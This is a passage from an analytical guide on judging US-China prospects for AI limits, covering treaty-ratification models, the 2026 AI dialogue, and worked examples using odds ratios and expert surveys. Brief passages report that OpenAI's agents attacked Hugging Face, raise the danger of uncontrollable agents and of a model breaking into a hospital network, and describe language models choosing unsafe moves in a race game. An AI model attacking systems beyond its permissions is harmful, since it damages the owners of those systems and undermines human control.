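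In their model, a politician cares about two things: the resources left over after military spending, and the country's share of some international prize, which depends on how much each side spends on arms. If a state spends a share m of its resources on the military and its rival spends f, the politician's payoff is

(1 − m) + h × m/(m + f),

where h is higher for hawks. Suppose the state now spends 15% and its rival 10%. A treaty would cut these to 10% and 5%, but the rival might cheat and stay at 10%.

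| Politician | No treaty | Rival complies | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (h = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| Hawk (h = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

A dovish president prefers the treaty even if the rival cheats, because the treaty gives them an excuse to cut military spending, while a hawkish president prefers it only if the rival complies. So when a hawkish president recommends a treaty, senators can infer that the president trusts the rival to keep it, but they learn much less when a dovish president recommends one.

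A dovish president can make up for this by winning the support of hawkish senators who know the subject, usually by promising more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear arms treaties. Nixon in 1972 and George W. Bush in 2002 had no trouble with ratification. Jimmy Carter nearly won approval of his 1979 treaty by offering higher defence spending, but a series of crises with the Soviet Union made the concessions he needed to offer too great. Obama won approval of the New START treaty in 2010 by agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear forces.

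A president seen as a dove on AI might have to offer something similar, such as more money for autonomous weapons in return for a limit on training the largest models. The agreement would then reduce the danger less than its text suggests. An assessor should count these side payments as part of the deal.

Elections can complicate the ratification of a treaty, even one negotiated by a hawkish president. During ratification of the INF Treaty, senators demanded the entire negotiating record, and some people feared that election politics would delay a decision until 1989 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012). A summit in Moscow at the end of May 1988 pushed the Senate to decide, and it approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Foreign governments can also try to use elections to their advantage. *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections* (Melnick and Smith, 2022) uses a model to show that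 the terms offered before an election can affect the election itself.

### American and Chinese politics in late 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 filled every seat in the House of Representatives and about a third of those in the Senate, but not the presidency. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the same officials remain in charge of any negotiation unless he replaces them. Vaynman's statistics cover changes of leader, changes of cabinet and public unrest, so the evidence for a midterm effect comes mainly from the Soviet memos of 1986. Those memos also discussed a scandal and a fall in Reagan's popularity, so it is hard to say how much the election itself mattered.

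The president's party loses House seats in most midterms, so a typical loss would give Beijing little reason to revise its view of American policy. New committee chairs could hold hearings on AI or change the terms of a bill on chip exports, whichever party controls each chamber. A treaty would still need votes from both parties, because it requires two-thirds of the Senate and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

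A larger change has taken place inside the administration. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. By the end of September 2026, the same administration had agreed to an AI dialogue with China and drawn up a safety accord with six companies. A Chinese official who had concluded that the US wasn't interested in AI safety now has some reason to doubt that, but only modestly, because neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI.

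In China, Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012 and has no public successor. Turnover has been higher in the armed forces. In October 2025 the Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the military. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia. This volatility among the elite could mean either that Xi is insecure or that he has removed the last people able to oppose him. It is also a poor guide to AI policy, which has been steady. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for the rapid spread of AI through the economy.

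Political volatility in one state helps cooperation only if the other side notices it and changes its mind. Vaynman could read the Soviet memos because one of the officials involved left his papers to an American archive. Outsiders can't read what Xi's advisers wrote about the midterms, so an assessor has to look for indirect signs, such as new instructions to negotiators or a sudden interest in inspection methods.

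The fall of two generals would probably not change some American analysts' minds. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, attributes China's aims to the Communist Party as a whole. NIPP (2026) writes that China strongly prefers international arms control for AI while investing in military technology for goals fundamentally at odds with American ones. In another article, NIPP says China gains by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up. Someone who holds this view would put the chance of cheating near 90% and see no reason to lower it.

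The political changes of 2026 therefore seem too small to open the risking path to verified limits on AI. They may still help with talks or an incident channel, where misjudging the rival would do little harm. Larger openings could come with the Chinese Party congress due in autumn 2027, if it brings in new leaders, and with the change of American president in January 2029. Negotiators who wait for such an opening before starting work may miss it. The INF Treaty took just over three years from Gorbachev's rise to the Senate's vote, even though the two sides had negotiated for two years before he took office. At that pace, an AI treaty begun after the 2026 midterms would be approved in early 2030.

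### Whether inspectors could check a limit on AI

The risking path also requires effective monitoring. In the earlier example, at a 50% chance of cheating, monitoring that costs 0.5 has to cut the loss from cheating from 6 to less than 3. If the loss is 1 when inspectors catch cheating early and 6 when they don't, they need a more than 60% chance of catching it early.

Inspection would be harder for AI than it was for missiles. Suppose a secret training run takes three months, and inspectors always find it if they visit while it is under way. One surprise visit a year would catch it about 25% of the time, three visits 58%, which is just short of what is needed, and four visits 68%. Devices that continuously recorded how chips were being used could catch more, much like the permanent watch at the missile factories, but each government would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with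 them.

NIPP raises a more basic objection. It argues that negotiators can't count and cap AI as they did missiles, because AI is a general-purpose technology and the real competition is over its inputs: computing power, chip factories, talent and energy. This is a good argument against limiting AI in general. It is weaker against limits on particular inputs, since inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use, though they can't cap talent in the same way.

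Inspectors who counted chips would still not know what the chips were doing. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of missile, so finding even one after the deadline proved a violation. A data centre full of advanced chips may be serving ordinary customers or training a forbidden model, and inspectors would have to examine what it was running to tell which. That could expose trade secrets, military projects or the models themselves. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, raised the same problem in 1988, when he said the United States would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections it wanted against the effect on its own security. In the example, if the cost of monitoring rises from 0.5 to more than 1, the deal at a 50% chance of cheating is no longer worth signing, even if inspectors are just as good at catching cheats.

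A temporary ban on new data centres above a certain size would avoid much of this difficulty. Satellites can detect construction, and inspectors could confirm that a building was unfinished without examining any code. But the ban would not cover existing data centres, where developers could keep improving their models. A limit on how developers use their existing chips would slow them more, but monitoring it well enough to satisfy distrustful rivals would require methods that no two states have yet tried on each other.

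## Judging relations between rival states: the United States and China in 2026

In September 2026, during a truce in their trade war, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. Better relations may have led to this agreement. To judge whether they did, an assessor needs to know how better or worse relations could affect AI talks, what the two governments agreed and when, and what else could have produced the same result.

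### Linkage and insulation

Linkage means that a quarrel on one issue stops talks on another. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Within days, China suspended climate talks and cooperation against drugs and cross-border crime, and cancelled several military meetings. The two presidents agreed to resume climate talks that November, but cooperation on drugs did not resume for another year. In July 2024, China also halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

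Suspending talks works best as a punishment when the other side wants them more, as the Biden administration seemed to want climate talks more than China did. If both governments fear an AI incident equally, the one that suspends AI talks hurts itself as much as its rival.

Insulation means that a narrow technical channel keeps working when relations turn hostile. The United States and Russia have notified each other of long-range missile launches since 1988, and continued to do so after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Such channels last because they take little effort to maintain, reveal little and are most useful when relations are worst. But states may not use the channels they have. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

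Linkage can also help hold an agreement together. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma (5 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 for a mutual race), cooperation needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. Suppose good trade relations are worth an extra 1 a year to each side, and breaking the AI agreement would end them for good. The required discount factor then falls to 0.4. But if a trade quarrel can also end the AI agreement, with a chance x each year, the requirement rises to 0.4/(1 − x), so linkage makes cooperation easier only if x is below 20%. An incident channel gives neither side much reason to cheat, so linking it to trade would do little to protect it and would expose it to every trade quarrel.

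### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The trade truce dates from autumn 2025, when Trump and Xi met in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China committed to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. The truce also capped tariffs and was due to expire on 10 November 2026.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. This account does not mention AI. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared it with Chinese announcements and found that neither government had confirmed an extension of the truce.

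AI became part of the formal results in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng. The next day, Bessent announced a formal AI dialogue with an "incident line", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials from both countries had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

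Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes:

- a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November;
- a bilateral channel for AI incidents;
- reciprocal tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods;
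- an extension of the trade arrangements behind the truce.

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, which describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words. The text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and presents the term as agreed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording. According to NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*, Bessent said the extension was for two months, so the truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

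Bessent described the dialogue more fully in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted it to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned that they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

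Six days later, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, and agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship.

The day after the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control".

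A working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, although Trump had threatened China and other economies with new tariffs of up to 20%, according to reports linked in Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two governments had also confirmed their next AI dialogue for 27 November.

### What was agreed and what was not

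| Rung | What the governments had announced by late November | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | A dialogue and plans for an incident channel | Public rules on when to send an alert and what happens next |
| Shared safety work | An expectation of exchanging testing methods | A published programme of exchanges |
| Declared limits | An oral understanding about military decisions | A written text and a definition of a "major" military action |
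| Verified limits | Nothing | A limit to verify |

The result belongs at the lowest level of cooperation. The incident channel was still mostly a plan in mid-November, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff it. Neither government accepted a limit on computing power, training larger models or using AI to develop better AI.

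The military understanding comes closest to a declared limit, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. It would also do little to slow the AI race, since a state can develop a more powerful model while keeping an officer in charge of its missiles. Xi and Joe Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more decisions, but the earlier one appeared in an official written account.

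American leaders kept cooperation separate from the race. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Bessent insisting that the United States "must stay ahead" and Trump telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". A government that believes this has a strong reason to race, even if it is willing to warn its rival about accidents.

### Why the talks began

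If alarm at AI incidents brought the governments together, the talks should have followed serious incidents, focused on similar dangers and quickly produced working arrangements. The timing and subject both fit, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Bessent mentioned both that attack and the danger of uncontrollable agents.

The slow progress on practical details fits this explanation less well, because two frightened governments could have named contact points and agreed on a few obvious triggers within weeks. Bessent also held OpenAI's managers responsible for the Hugging Face attack and said AI companies could slow down whenever they wanted, which suggests he saw the problem as mainly domestic. In November, he claimed any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. This claim is hard to reconcile with his September comments and makes a shared view of the danger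 less likely.

AI was on the two countries' agenda before the July attack. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credited the May summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI. The incidents may therefore have sped up talks that would have happened anyway.

If the trade truce was the main cause of the AI dialogue, the same officials should have handled trade and AI, and the AI talks should have started and stopped with the truce. The first part fits very well, since Bessent and He led both sets of talks and the AI dialogue was part of a round of trade consultations. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman called exchanges on AI "integral" to the relationship the leaders wanted to build.

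China also had reason to value the truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing, facing economic problems at home, wanted to buy time and prevent new tariffs and export controls. An AI dialogue would have been an easy way to show that the relationship was productive. Trump, for his part, delayed tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen meeting, telling reporters that he didn't want to insult China just before he arrived.

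The timing is less favourable to this explanation. Comparing three dates helps to separate the truce from the incidents:

| Date | Trade relations | AI incidents | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | New American tariffs on the day of the talks | Before the 2026 attacks | One meeting in Geneva |
| May 2026 | Truce | Before the Hugging Face attack | Nothing in the American account |
| September 2026 | Truce | After the Hugging Face attack | A dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel |

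The Geneva meeting shows that the two countries could talk about AI without a trade truce. By May 2026, the truce had lasted for more than six months without producing a formal AI dialogue, so it was probably not enough by itself. The incidents are the most obvious change between May and September, though officials also had four more months to prepare.

Some invented probabilities show how these clues balance. Suppose an assessor first thinks the truce and the incidents are equally likely to have been the main cause. Suppose also that the dialogue had a 70% chance of being held inside trade talks if the truce was the main cause, and a 20% chance if the incidents were. Its being held there then raises the probability of the truce explanation from 50% to 78%. If the dialogue also had a 20% chance of starting soon after the July attack under the truce explanation, and a 60% chance under the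 incidents explanation, the two clues together put the truce explanation at 54%. The best reading seems to be that both causes contributed, with the incidents giving the governments an urgent subject that they could discuss in the trade talks.

The remaining explanation for the talks is that the technological gap had become too small for either side to feel safe. If so, the talks should have followed signs that China was catching up, and each side should have been willing to accept a limit if the other did. Some evidence suggests that the United States was worried. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, interprets the agreement as recognizing that the two countries are serious competitors, and the November chip rule suggests that Washington did not assume it would keep its lead.

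But neither side offered to slow down, and American officials sounded confident in public. Trump described the American lead as large, and Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was probably many years behind. Leaders have good reasons to exaggerate a lead, so these statements are weak evidence of what either man believed. The gap also seems to have changed too gradually to explain why the dialogue began in September.

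Models differ on whether a small gap helps cooperation. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with the full winner's advantage and low uncertainty, the trailing state will pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.9 if the lead is 0.3, but 2.8 if the lead is 0.1. But the model leaves out the expense of racing, so a state with almost no hope of winning never gives up. If racing were expensive, a large gap might lead the trailing state to stop, while a small one would keep it in the race.

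### How much more the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects cooperation to be harder because China trails the United States only narrowly in AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports his view that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most that the current relationship can support. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) similarly predicted after the May summit that future meetings would manage tensions without resolving the main conflicts.

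Even so, McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University argues that a conversation about risk is the easiest place to start. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, did not expect major breakthroughs in November but thought that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later cooperation.

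The disagreement is mainly about whether small steps lead to larger ones. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is candid about AI accidents. A candid rival would report a given accident 80% of the time, and a secretive one 30%. After one report, the government's estimate rises to 73%, and after a second to 88%. The channel could build trust this way, but mainly trust that the rival will report accidents, because a state can be honest about a runaway agent and still refuse to slow its AI development.

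The two governments also have to use the channel for warnings before it can build trust. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks the channel could be useful when tensions are high but will last only if the governments protect the sensitive information involved. For example, a warning that a model has broken into a hospital's network may reveal how the network was vulnerable and what the model can do.

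The results since September slightly favour McGuire. Two months after the state visit, and after another meeting between the presidents, the only new commitment on AI was an oral one about military decisions. But two months is a short time, and the optimists' argument depends on what happens once the dialogue becomes routine. Regular meetings between technical staff, an agreed list of reportable incidents or a first exchange of test results would be better evidence for their view than another friendly summit.

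It is also uncertain whether the channel would survive a serious quarrel. The quarrel over the November chip rule concerned AI itself and did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, but China was hosting leaders from around the Pacific and had strong reasons not to spoil the summit. The officials who run the AI dialogue spend most of their time on tariffs, which makes it easier to tie the dialogue to trade disputes than if engineers ran it. The dialogue therefore seems much more likely to be suspended in a trade crisis than an established missile-notification system would be.

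### What a single case leaves open

Nobody can observe what would have happened in September 2026 without the truce, the attack on Hugging Face, or two leaders who wanted to display a good relationship. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If their personal relationship mattered as much as he implied, the same economic conditions might not have led to cooperation under different leaders.

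Official texts are good evidence of what governments were willing to announce, but not of why they acted. China might have agreed to talk because it feared AI accidents, wanted lower tariffs or hoped to learn about American models, and any of these motives could have led to the same sentence in a list of results. The case also offers no evidence on how to reach limits on development, since neither side agreed to any.

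The truce is due to expire on 10 January 2027, and what happens then could help distinguish between some of these explanations. If the truce collapses but the AI dialogue continues, that would be good evidence of insulation. If both stop, linkage becomes more likely, unless something else, such as a crisis over Taiwan, ended both. An assessor would learn very little from another extension, because every explanation is consistent with talks continuing while trade relations are calm.

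## Estimating the size of an effect and checking the result

Knowing that a recession could help or hurt cooperation is not much use without some idea of how much. Nobody has measured how a background condition changes the chance of an agreement between AI rivals, so an assessor has to use numbers from four other kinds of evidence.

| Source of numbers | What it can supply | Main weakness for AI rivals |
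|---|---|---|
| Past rivalries | A baseline and rough effect sizes | Agreements are rare, and conditions tend to change together |
| Experiments with people | Evidence that one thing causes another | Stakes are small, and the players are not governments |
| Simulation games | Chains of events that nobody had thought of | Designers and players shape the outcome |
| Expert judgement | Estimates where there are no data | Experts may share the same mistaken assumptions |

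### Odds ratios and past rivalries

Borrowed numbers are easiest to use as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies those odds. The condition makes the event more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1.

Multiplying a probability can push it above 100%. Clary found that rivalries were more than three times as likely to end under favourable conditions. Tripling a 2% chance gives 6%, but tripling a 40% chance gives 120%. Tripling the odds instead raises 2% to 5.8% and 40% to 67%.

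History can also supply the baseline, which is the chance of an agreement without the condition. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or less than one a year among all the states in the world. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on a proposed pause by the United States and China, also accepts that such agreements are rare. But it argues that cooperation on a pause between two leading AI powers would be easier because there are few players and they share a large stake. If so, the baseline for AI should be somewhat higher than the historical rate.

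Odds ratios are very uncertain when events are rare. Suppose a historian finds five agreements in 100 years of rivalry that had a slump and five in 200 years that did not. The odds ratio is about 2.1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 7.3, so the data are consistent with slumps making agreements either more or less likely.

### People in a laboratory AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, is the closest experiment to an AI race. It uses a version of the idealised race that Han and colleagues modelled. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran a company that raced against one other company. In every round, each company chose between safe work, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe work, which moved it one and a half steps and had a larger immediate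 payoff.

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front won a prize of 100 points, but might suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the company had worked unsafely, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would work more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found almost no difference. They also expected people's choices in a separate gambling task to predict how much risk they took in the race, but those choices didn't.

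The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing how people behaved in the first two. People in this group chose unsafe work somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree that higher risk went with less unsafe work.)

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict in advance. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was what the rival had done in the previous round. Among players who had just worked safely, the odds of switching to unsafe work were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just worked unsafely. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

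The effect of falling behind was weaker. After a round in which both players had worked safely, each step behind multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.3, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. This result only just reached statistical significance, and only when the analysis accounted for each player's first choice. Among players who had just worked unsafely, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to do it again.

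For states, the experiment supports the idea that one side's recklessness encourages the other's and, more weakly, that a side that falls behind takes more risks. It can't be used to estimate an odds ratio for a recession, because the groups differed only in the risk of a setback. A setback also hurt only the company affected, whereas an AI catastrophe could hurt both rivals. The players couldn't negotiate, so the experiment can't show what would make them sign an agreement.

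### Language models in the same race

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have started using language models as players instead. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compares 420 sequences of play by seven language models with 340 by people from the July experiment. The table shows how often each chose unsafe work in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
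|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

A researcher who used GPT-5-nano in place of people would conclude that competitors are careful, while one who used a Gemini model would conclude that they are reckless. GPT-5.4-nano is close to the human average, but for different reasons. Pham and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict each player's next choice. The rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive importance for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. A condition that made rivals behave worse might therefore affect people strongly but barely affect this model.

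The models also varied less than people did. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play into 11 patterns. People produced all 11, while Claude Opus 5 produced only two.

Telling a model that its company's head was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. In people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to unsafe choices. Adding a sentence about a recession to a model's instructions would therefore show how the model responds to that sentence, which may be a poor guide to how a recession affects people.

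Pham and colleagues also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoffs 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but a sensible-looking move is not evidence that a model has understood the game. Language models are best used to find confusing instructions before people play.

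### What simulation games can reveal

Simulation games come closer to the decisions governments face. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually played the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, they made policy and assigned researchers, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then decided what happened next, often using dice.

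An independent colleague asked the three main facilitators what they had learned, and they agreed on several patterns:

- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or share the development of the most advanced AI, and at least one team usually broke it.
- No team chose to delay deploying the most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators nearly always offered the choice.
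- American elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one usually disrupted trust and agreements.
- Interruptions to the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the teams trust each other less.

These are the facilitators' memories, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how many games ended in each way. Facilitators kept written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators had also designed the game and compared notes during those years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. Many players belonged to groups interested in AI risk. Most games took place in Britain and the United States, so the behaviour of the "Chinese" teams is better evidence of how Western players imagine China than of how China would behave.

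Real events have since differed from some of these patterns. In 2026, OpenAI shelved a release over safety concerns and Anthropic delayed training a model, though neither company faced the choice players had at the end of the game, which was whether to deploy a system that would settle the race. The administration that agreed to the AI dialogue with China was also Republican.

Using the game to estimate a recession's effect would mean running it hundreds of times, both with a recession and without one. If a recession raised the share of games that end in an agreement from 10% to 18%, researchers would need about 290 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the pace of Intelligence Rising, that would take more than 50 years. A few games can still show how a recession might matter, such as through a budget fight that the assessor had not considered.

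### Asking experts

Expert judgement is the easiest of the four sources to misread. For *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) asked specialists in AI, security and risk to rate 47 features of possible futures. They received 79 surveys on how likely each feature was and 42 on how much it would affect security and stability. The second number may be lower because the questions about impact were hard.

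| Relations between rivals | Likelihood score | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 37 | 13 |
| Isolation | 49 | 60 |
| Monopolisation | 63 | 71 |
| Arms race | 67 | 86 |

Respondents to this survey rated the likelihood of each outcome separately, and the outcomes can overlap. The four scores therefore add up to 216, and the score of 37 for cooperation can't be read as a 37% chance. These experts thought an arms race was more likely than cooperation and much more dangerous, but their scores can't serve as a baseline for any particular agreement. The scores are also from 2022, before ChatGPT and the events that led to the US-China dialogue.

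Kilian and colleagues found that respondents with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered answers than experienced ones. But they warn that experts have a poor record of predicting AI, and that recent events can influence people's judgments too much. Experts may also agree with one another only because they have read the same papers.

To get a usable number, an assessor should ask each expert for the chance of a specific agreement by a specific date if a recession happens, and the chance if it doesn't. Answers of 15% and 10% give an odds ratio of about 1.6. Experts should answer separately before discussing their reasons. The assessor should keep the individual answers as well as the average, because an even split over whether a recession would help or hurt is more important than the average.

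### A worked example: recession in both countries

Would a recession in both the United States and China raise the chance of an agreed limit on AI training? Every probability and odds ratio in this example is hypothetical.

"A limit on training" can mean very different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes restrictions on the size of new training runs that could range from mild limits to a complete stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a much more ambitious agreement, in which the two countries lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence and check each other's compliance.

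This example uses an easier target. By the end of 2029, both governments must have publicly promised, in the same written text, not to allow any training run above a stated amount of computing power. They don't need to agree on inspections, so this is a declared limit. An incident channel or a joint statement on AI safety would not count.

The assessor also has to define the recession. Suppose it begins in 2027 for reasons unrelated to AI, American output shrinks for at least two quarters, and Chinese growth falls at least three percentage points below forecasts. The assessor compares this with the same three years without a recession, and puts the chance of a limit in that case at 10%, or about 3.5% a year.

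The model has to include the cost of racing and the prize, because a recession seems most likely to change these. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no development costs, so the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a better choice. As the earlier example of a slump showed, a recession can help or hurt cooperation in that game, depending on how much it raises the prize compared with the cost of racing. The evidence is also divided. Clary's history of rivalries suggests that slumps lead to peace, while the experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that they lead to conflict.

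The assessor chooses an odds ratio of 2 for the optimistic case. This is lower than Clary's threefold increase, which also required the absence of veto players, and it allows for private investors paying for much of AI development. The assessor chooses 0.5 for the pessimistic case to give the two directions equal strength, though no study supports that exact number.

A 10% chance means odds of 1/9. Doubling the odds gives 2/9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18.2%. Halving them gives 1/18, which is a probability of 1/19, or 5.3%.

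| Hypothetical case | Chance of a limit by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| No recession | 10% |
| Recession makes a limit less likely (odds ratio 0.5) | 5.3% |
| Recession makes a limit more likely (odds ratio 2) | 18.2% |
| Equal weight on both recession cases | 11.7% |

If the assessor reported only the 11.7%, readers would think that a recession helps a little, although neither case predicts a small improvement. The average is above 10% because doubling the odds adds 8.2 percentage points while halving them takes away only 4.7. If the assessor averaged the two odds ratios on a logarithmic scale instead, they would cancel out and the answer would be exactly 10%. For these weights, 11.7% is the right number for placing a bet, but someone deciding what to do about a recession needs to know that the direction of the effect is in doubt.

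The next step is to find evidence that would settle the direction of the effect, and government budgets are a good candidate. If both governments cut AI spending along with everything else, the assessor might raise the weight on the optimistic case from 50% to 80%, which would put the chance of a limit at 15.6%. If they protect AI spending, the weight might fall to 20%, which would put the chance at 7.8%. A negotiator could prepare a proposal now and wait for the budgets before deciding how hard to push it.

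The assessor should also test how easily the answer changes sign. With these odds ratios, a recession hurts only if the pessimistic case has a weight of more than about 63%, which brings the average below the 10% baseline. There is currently some reason for pessimism, since China's "AI Plus" plan and American officials' talk of winning both suggest that leaders expect great benefits from AI.

Past cases don't settle whether downturns make cooperation more or less likely, either. In April 1930, six months after the Wall Street crash, Britain, Japan and the United States signed a treaty limiting their navies. But a disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932, during the Depression, failed after Germany walked out. The United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, after a recession in both countries, but a more obvious reason for them to negotiate was that the previous treaty was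 about to expire.

All of these figures apply only if the recession happens. If the chance of that is 15%, the overall chance of a limit is 0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 11.7%, or about 10.3%. The possibility of a recession therefore hardly changes a general forecast, though an actual recession might matter a great deal.

On this assessment, if both countries had a recession, the chance of a declared limit by the end of 2029 might fall from 10% to about 5% or rise to about 18%. We don't know which is more likely. Cuts to government AI spending would be a sign that the chance had risen.

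### Common errors and how to spot them

The sign of an effect can depend on which model is used. In a simple analysis of the July experiment, each step ahead of the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by 1.11. In a fuller analysis, which separated players according to what both had just done, each step multiplied the odds by 0.74 after a round in which both had worked safely. A reader who saw only the simple analysis might wrongly conclude that being ahead makes people slightly more reckless. If an assessment contains only one model, the reader can't tell whether a second reasonable model would give the opposite answer.

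Double counting usually makes an effect look too large. Suppose an assessor thinks that a recession and a change of government each double the odds of a limit. From a 10% baseline, two independent doublings multiply the odds by 4 and give a probability of 30.8%. But if the recession helps only because voters blame the government for it and elect a new one, the two doublings are the same effect counted twice, and the right answer is 18.2%. An assessor can check for this by asking whether, without one condition, the other would still have happened and had its full effect. If the effects overlap only partly, the probability is between 18.2% and 30.8%.

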